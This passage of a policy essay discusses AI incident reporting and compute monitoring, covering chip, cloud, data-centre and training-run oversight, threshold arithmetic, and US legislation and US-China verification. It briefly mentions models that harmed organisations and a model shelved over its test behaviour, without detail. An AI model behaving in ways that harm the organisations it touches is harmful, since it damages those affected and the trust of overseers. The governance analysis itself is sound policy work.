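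As in aviation, the body that receives incident reports should not also impose fines. A non-profit or a contractor could run the database under a law that protects the reports and limits who can see them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the technical knowledge but would be a poor host while the White House can restrict what it publishes. Whichever body runs the database, employees should be able to report to it directly, and it should have to read what victims send.

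Developers should also have to notify the organisations their models have harmed within a few days of identifying those organisations. Anthropic took three days to do this. There is a precedent for such a rule, as KQED notes that Californian companies must already disclose when hackers steal personal data.

Investigating serious incidents requires the power to demand logs and interview staff. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants the US government to send in independent evaluators such as METR, because they know the technology and already work with the companies. Leicht acknowledges that this familiarity could make them too lenient, but expects a government mandate to reduce that risk. Newsom has now signed SB 813, which allows California to recognise private verifiers. The state could use them for these investigations, provided that no verifier investigates a company it has already approved.

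The confidential body would then send a short notice to the public record within about 30 days. The notice would give a shared incident number, the type of model, what went wrong, and what other developers should check, but leave out anything that could help an attacker. The yearly summaries that California and New York plan are much too slow, since METR's measure of AI ability doubles more than three times in a year. If a notice makes the company easy to identify, as it often will, the body should name the company.

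The AI Incident Database and the OECD could publish these notices alongside their own entries. If the public record is kept outside government, no official can quietly delete an embarrassing case, and press reports would reveal incidents that developers had failed to file. A levy like New York's could fund both parts. To avoid a repeat of April 2025, the public record should have more than one funder, at least a year's notice before any contract ends, and complete copies in several countries.

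The work would probably need few people. If developers ran 10 million risky agent tests a year and Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 held, they would report about 425 runs. Spending 40 hours on each would take roughly ten full-time analysts. Other developers' rates could easily be several times higher or lower, but even 50 analysts would cost far less than a laboratory the size of UK AISI.

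## Who should monitor computing power?

Compute monitoring can give a government earlier warning than incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. Training a frontier model requires many specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Companies already hold most of the records. The open questions are who else should see them and who should check their accuracy.

### What each level shows

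A government could track chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud accounts through which customers rent them, or the training runs that use them.

| Level | Who already holds the information | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location | Chipmakers, server makers and exporters | The buyer and the delivery address | Who uses the chips now, and for what |
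| Cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Who rents computing power and how much | The customer's training data and safety tests |
| Data centres | Owners, power companies and local permit offices | Size, power capacity and opening date | Which developer uses the site |
| Training runs | The developer | The total number of operations | What the finished model can do |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud companies could probably distinguish a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model, and estimate how many operations each took. But they can't confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

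None of these records measures danger. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and a perfect log of the chips that trained it would not have revealed the problem. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, according to the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If models trained with less computing became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Compute records are therefore useful for deciding which developers to examine, but they can't replace an examination by evaluators.

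### How long it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations

The time a training run needs to reach the threshold is

T = 10²⁶ / (N × s × u)

where N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* measures data centres in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of these chips and achieves 40% utilisation. Together they perform

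100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹

operations per second, and reach 10²⁶ in about 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days.

In late 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis and one of the largest sites, had the computing power of 1.112 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| H100-equivalents in the run | Utilisation | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 146 days |
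| 100,000 | 40% | 14.6 days |
| 111,200 (a tenth of Colossus 2) | 40% | 13 days |
| 1,112,000 (all of Colossus 2) | 40% | 32 hours |
| 1,112,000 (all of Colossus 2) | 20% | 63 hours |

An outsider can estimate how many chips a site holds and how fast they are, but only the operator knows their utilisation, how many were used for a given model, and for how long. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a month. That is enough to train one model at 23 times the threshold, or 25 models that each stay below it. The operator could also use the chips only to answer users' questions, without training any model, and the building would look the same from above in all three cases.

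The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model gets rewards for good results) towards the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model in one company's data centre, then another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to refine it in a second company's. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold, but neither company has hosted a run that passes it alone. A regulator would need the developer's own total for each model and the data-centre operators' records to check it.

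### Cloud companies as checkers

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify those customers' claims, and in some cases deny them service. For example, if a customer claimed to be training several small models, the cloud company would check this against the customer's actual usage and alert the regulator to any mismatch. It could also refuse to provide computing power for a very large training run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

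This would be fairly cheap, because cloud companies already keep many of these records for billing. There are also far fewer companies that can host frontier training than there are banks, so a regulator could get to know each one well.

But several of the biggest cloud companies build AI models themselves or have close ties to a developer. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A cloud company that reported a major customer would risk losing that customer, and might also reduce the value of its own investment in it. With a competitor, it would be tempted to scrutinize too much, because the competitor's usage could reveal when a new model was nearly ready. A law could require the staff who check customers to work separately from the company's own model developers, and forbid them to share what they learn.

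SpaceXAI both runs Colossus 2 and develops models, so there is no independent cloud company to monitor its computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal computing, so that it could not avoid them by saying it had no customers, but the company would still be checking itself. A public inspector would have to compare the developer's reported total with the data centre's logs, and sometimes visit without notice, as the engineering colleges did at Gujarat's factories.

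### The lesson from banks

Banks already do similar work when they verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to a government financial intelligence unit. Private companies collect the information because they see the transactions, and the public body analyses it because only it can combine reports from many banks.

The system produces far too many reports. American financial firms file millions a year, and investigators can follow up on only a small share. Suppose a report costs a bank $500 in staff time, while failing to report a criminal could bring a $5 million fine. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to that fine. It will therefore report many customers who are almost certainly innocent, which makes the serious cases harder to find.

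Compute monitoring could avoid much of this, because a cloud company can count operations instead of guessing at motives. But the rule would have to count only operations used for training. If operators had to report every 10²⁶ operations regardless of purpose, Colossus 2 alone would generate about 23 reports a month.

A threshold this high also spares ordinary customers. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million H100-hours, which would cost about $70 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Cloud companies could start reporting at a tenth of the threshold, to give the regulator some warning, and still ignore every customer that spends less than about $7 million on training a model.

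### Location checks by chipmakers

Nvidia designs most of the chips used by frontier developers other than Google and Amazon, and it has built software that can estimate where its chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* explains that the software measures how long a chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Signals move more slowly through cables, so in practice the chip will be closer. This check can rule out another continent more easily than a neighbouring country.

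Nvidia presents its monitoring software as an optional service that helps data centres track temperature, power use and performance. It came first to the company's Blackwell chips. Customers install the software themselves, so a customer who wants to hide something can leave it out.

Nvidia's trade association has resisted compulsory chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a claim by Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. But Nvidia had by then announced software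 that can indicate which country a chip is in, which makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

Sellers have little incentive to police buyers, because each buyer they turn away is a lost sale. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server company, with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that in December Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of knowing that chips had gone to China. Neither allegation proves that Nvidia ignored smuggling, but the incentive exists whether or not they are true. A public body should therefore decide which customers must use the location checks, and chipmakers should build them.

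### Counting data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI, a non-profit, tracks data centres without anyone's permission. It finds them through news stories, company announcements and satellite images, in which AI data centres stand out by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power is available to the computers. Epoch estimates the number of chips from that power and the types of chip the owner was buying at the time.

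The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. But the analysts have also made large mistakes. Epoch's model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because they had misidentified the type of cooling. Epoch now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

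Epoch's database covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. Many smaller sites are missing, and coverage is best in the United States.

Epoch often can't tell which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because rental deals are secret and Epoch can't compel anyone to disclose them. Its best evidence on future plans often comes from permits, which local governments require because backup diesel generators pollute the air. So even monitoring by a non-profit depends on public regulation, and it works less well where permits aren't online.

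Epoch's work is still valuable as a check on everyone else. If a developer told a regulator that it had 100,000 chips at a site where Epoch saw enough cooling for 500,000, the regulator would know to ask questions. Epoch also publishes its estimates and methods, so a government can't suppress them and other researchers can correct them.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The US government has strong powers over chips that leave the country and very little information about those that stay.

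| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | In force | Who wants to export controlled chips, and to whom |
| Customer-identity rule for cloud companies | Proposed in 2024; President Trump revoked the AI order behind it in January 2025 | Foreign customers' identities and their largest training runs |
| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | The location and user of each exported chip |
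| FRONTIER Act registry | Before Congress | Which companies are large frontier developers |

The customer-identity rule, which followed an executive order by President Biden, would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to American customers with very large training runs, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American developer. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to foreign customers who use controlled chips through the cloud, but it would also leave out American customers.

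The Chip Security Act has advanced further than most such bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In July, supporters moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support grew in November after allegations about links between Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. By Reuters' count, at least four chip-export bills had active backing (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

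On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of them would pass, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He is not a neutral forecaster, but the defence bill almost always passes, so anything Congress adds to it has a good chance of becoming law.

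In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed one version as an amendment to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a security check on every covered chip exported. The check could be an inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or an electronic location check. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", a way to disable a chip remotely.

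The flexibility has a drawback. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one option, and that the bill calls for "periodic" visits instead of surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's text supports the criticism. Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations by requiring some unannounced visits.

A larger limitation is that the amendment excludes chips inside the United States. Most of the large data centres in Epoch's database are there, including Colossus 2 and the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, with the equivalent of about a million H100s. The government could know the location of every exported chip in Malaysia but have no record of what developers were training at a much larger data centre in Texas. The FRONTIER Act's registry would identify the developers, but it depends on their own declarations. Congress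 could give the registry's staff the right to check those declarations against data-centre operators' records.

### Weighing the options

| Who monitors | Main conflict of interest | Access to trade secrets | Cost | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Earns money from the buyers it checks | Customers' chip locations and performance | Low once the software exists | Can refuse to sell |
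| Cloud company | May build models or invest in developers | Competitors' computing use | Low, because it already keeps many of the records | Can cut off its own customers |
| Non-profit | Depends on donors | Little, since it uses mostly public sources | Analysts and satellite images | None |
| Government | Promotes its own AI industry and buys from it | Potentially every company's records | Modest if companies collect the data | Can demand records and impose penalties |

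Public monitoring need not cost the government much, because companies would do most of the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office also expects the bill's direct demands on private firms to cost less than $214 million a year, but this covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. It leaves out what exporters would spend on location checks, because new conditions for getting a licence don't legally count as direct demands.

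The strongest argument for a public body is that it can compel companies to disclose their computing use. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but it can't demand records from a rival cloud company or from a developer with its own data centre. Only a government can require everyone to report in the same way and then combine the reports.

That power also makes state surveillance the main risk. A government that could watch every training run as it happened would know which companies were close to releasing a new model, and could use this against a developer it disliked. The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. Governments also have trade interests. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that lawmakers want more oversight of the Commerce Department's handling of export policy. The same department would run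 both the chip records and the FRONTIER Act's registry.

As Heim and colleagues suggest, cloud companies can keep detailed records themselves and hand them over only when the law requires it, for example in response to a warrant. The regulator would routinely receive only a few facts about each very large run, such as the developer's name, the number of operations and the dates. It should have to record its reason whenever it asks for more, and an auditor outside the department should review those requests. Personal privacy is a smaller problem than in banking, because almost all developers training models at this scale are companies.

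Cloud companies and developers should keep the records of computing use, as long as a public body can inspect them. Epoch AI and similar groups can check the official totals against what they observe from outside. Long contracts would suit secure storage of the records better than analysis of them, because the definition of a large training run will keep changing.

### When rival states have to trust the result

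If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, neither would trust the other's word or the other's companies. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do. A location check that sends signals to an American company's servers could help enforce American export controls, but China would be unlikely to trust the results. The check also would not cover chips that Chinese companies design.

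Satellite images avoid some of this distrust, because each country can take its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using them alongside other methods to verify future AI agreements. The images would be better at justifying an inspection than at proving a violation. Suppose an agreement capped data centres at 500 megawatts and analysts estimated that one had 600. If that estimate could be off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 430 to 840 megawatts, so the data centre might be within the cap. Images also can't show whether a data centre is training a model.

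Inspectors would have to enter the data centres to find that out. A joint body with staff from both countries could read the operators' logs, count chips and arrive at short notice, which Rehman notes is normal in nuclear inspections. Each side would have to open its own data centres, so American law could no longer exempt chips in the United States. The two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to count operations, because a chip performs far more per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

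Inspectors, many of whom would come from a rival state, could see valuable secrets. "Confidential computing" processes data in protected areas of a chip, where even the machine's owner can't read it. This might eventually let a developer prove how it had trained a model without revealing the model, though Heim and colleagues say this needs more research. The rival state would also have to rely on whoever designed the chip, so engineers from both countries would have to examine the design and test randomly chosen chips.

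Military data centres may be the hardest obstacle. Both governments would want to keep inspectors out of them, but a large exemption would make the limit meaningless, because the same chips can train military or commercial models. The two sides could allow each other a small, fixed amount of uninspected computing. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁶ operations in five months, so the exemption would have to be much smaller than that if the agreed limit were close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
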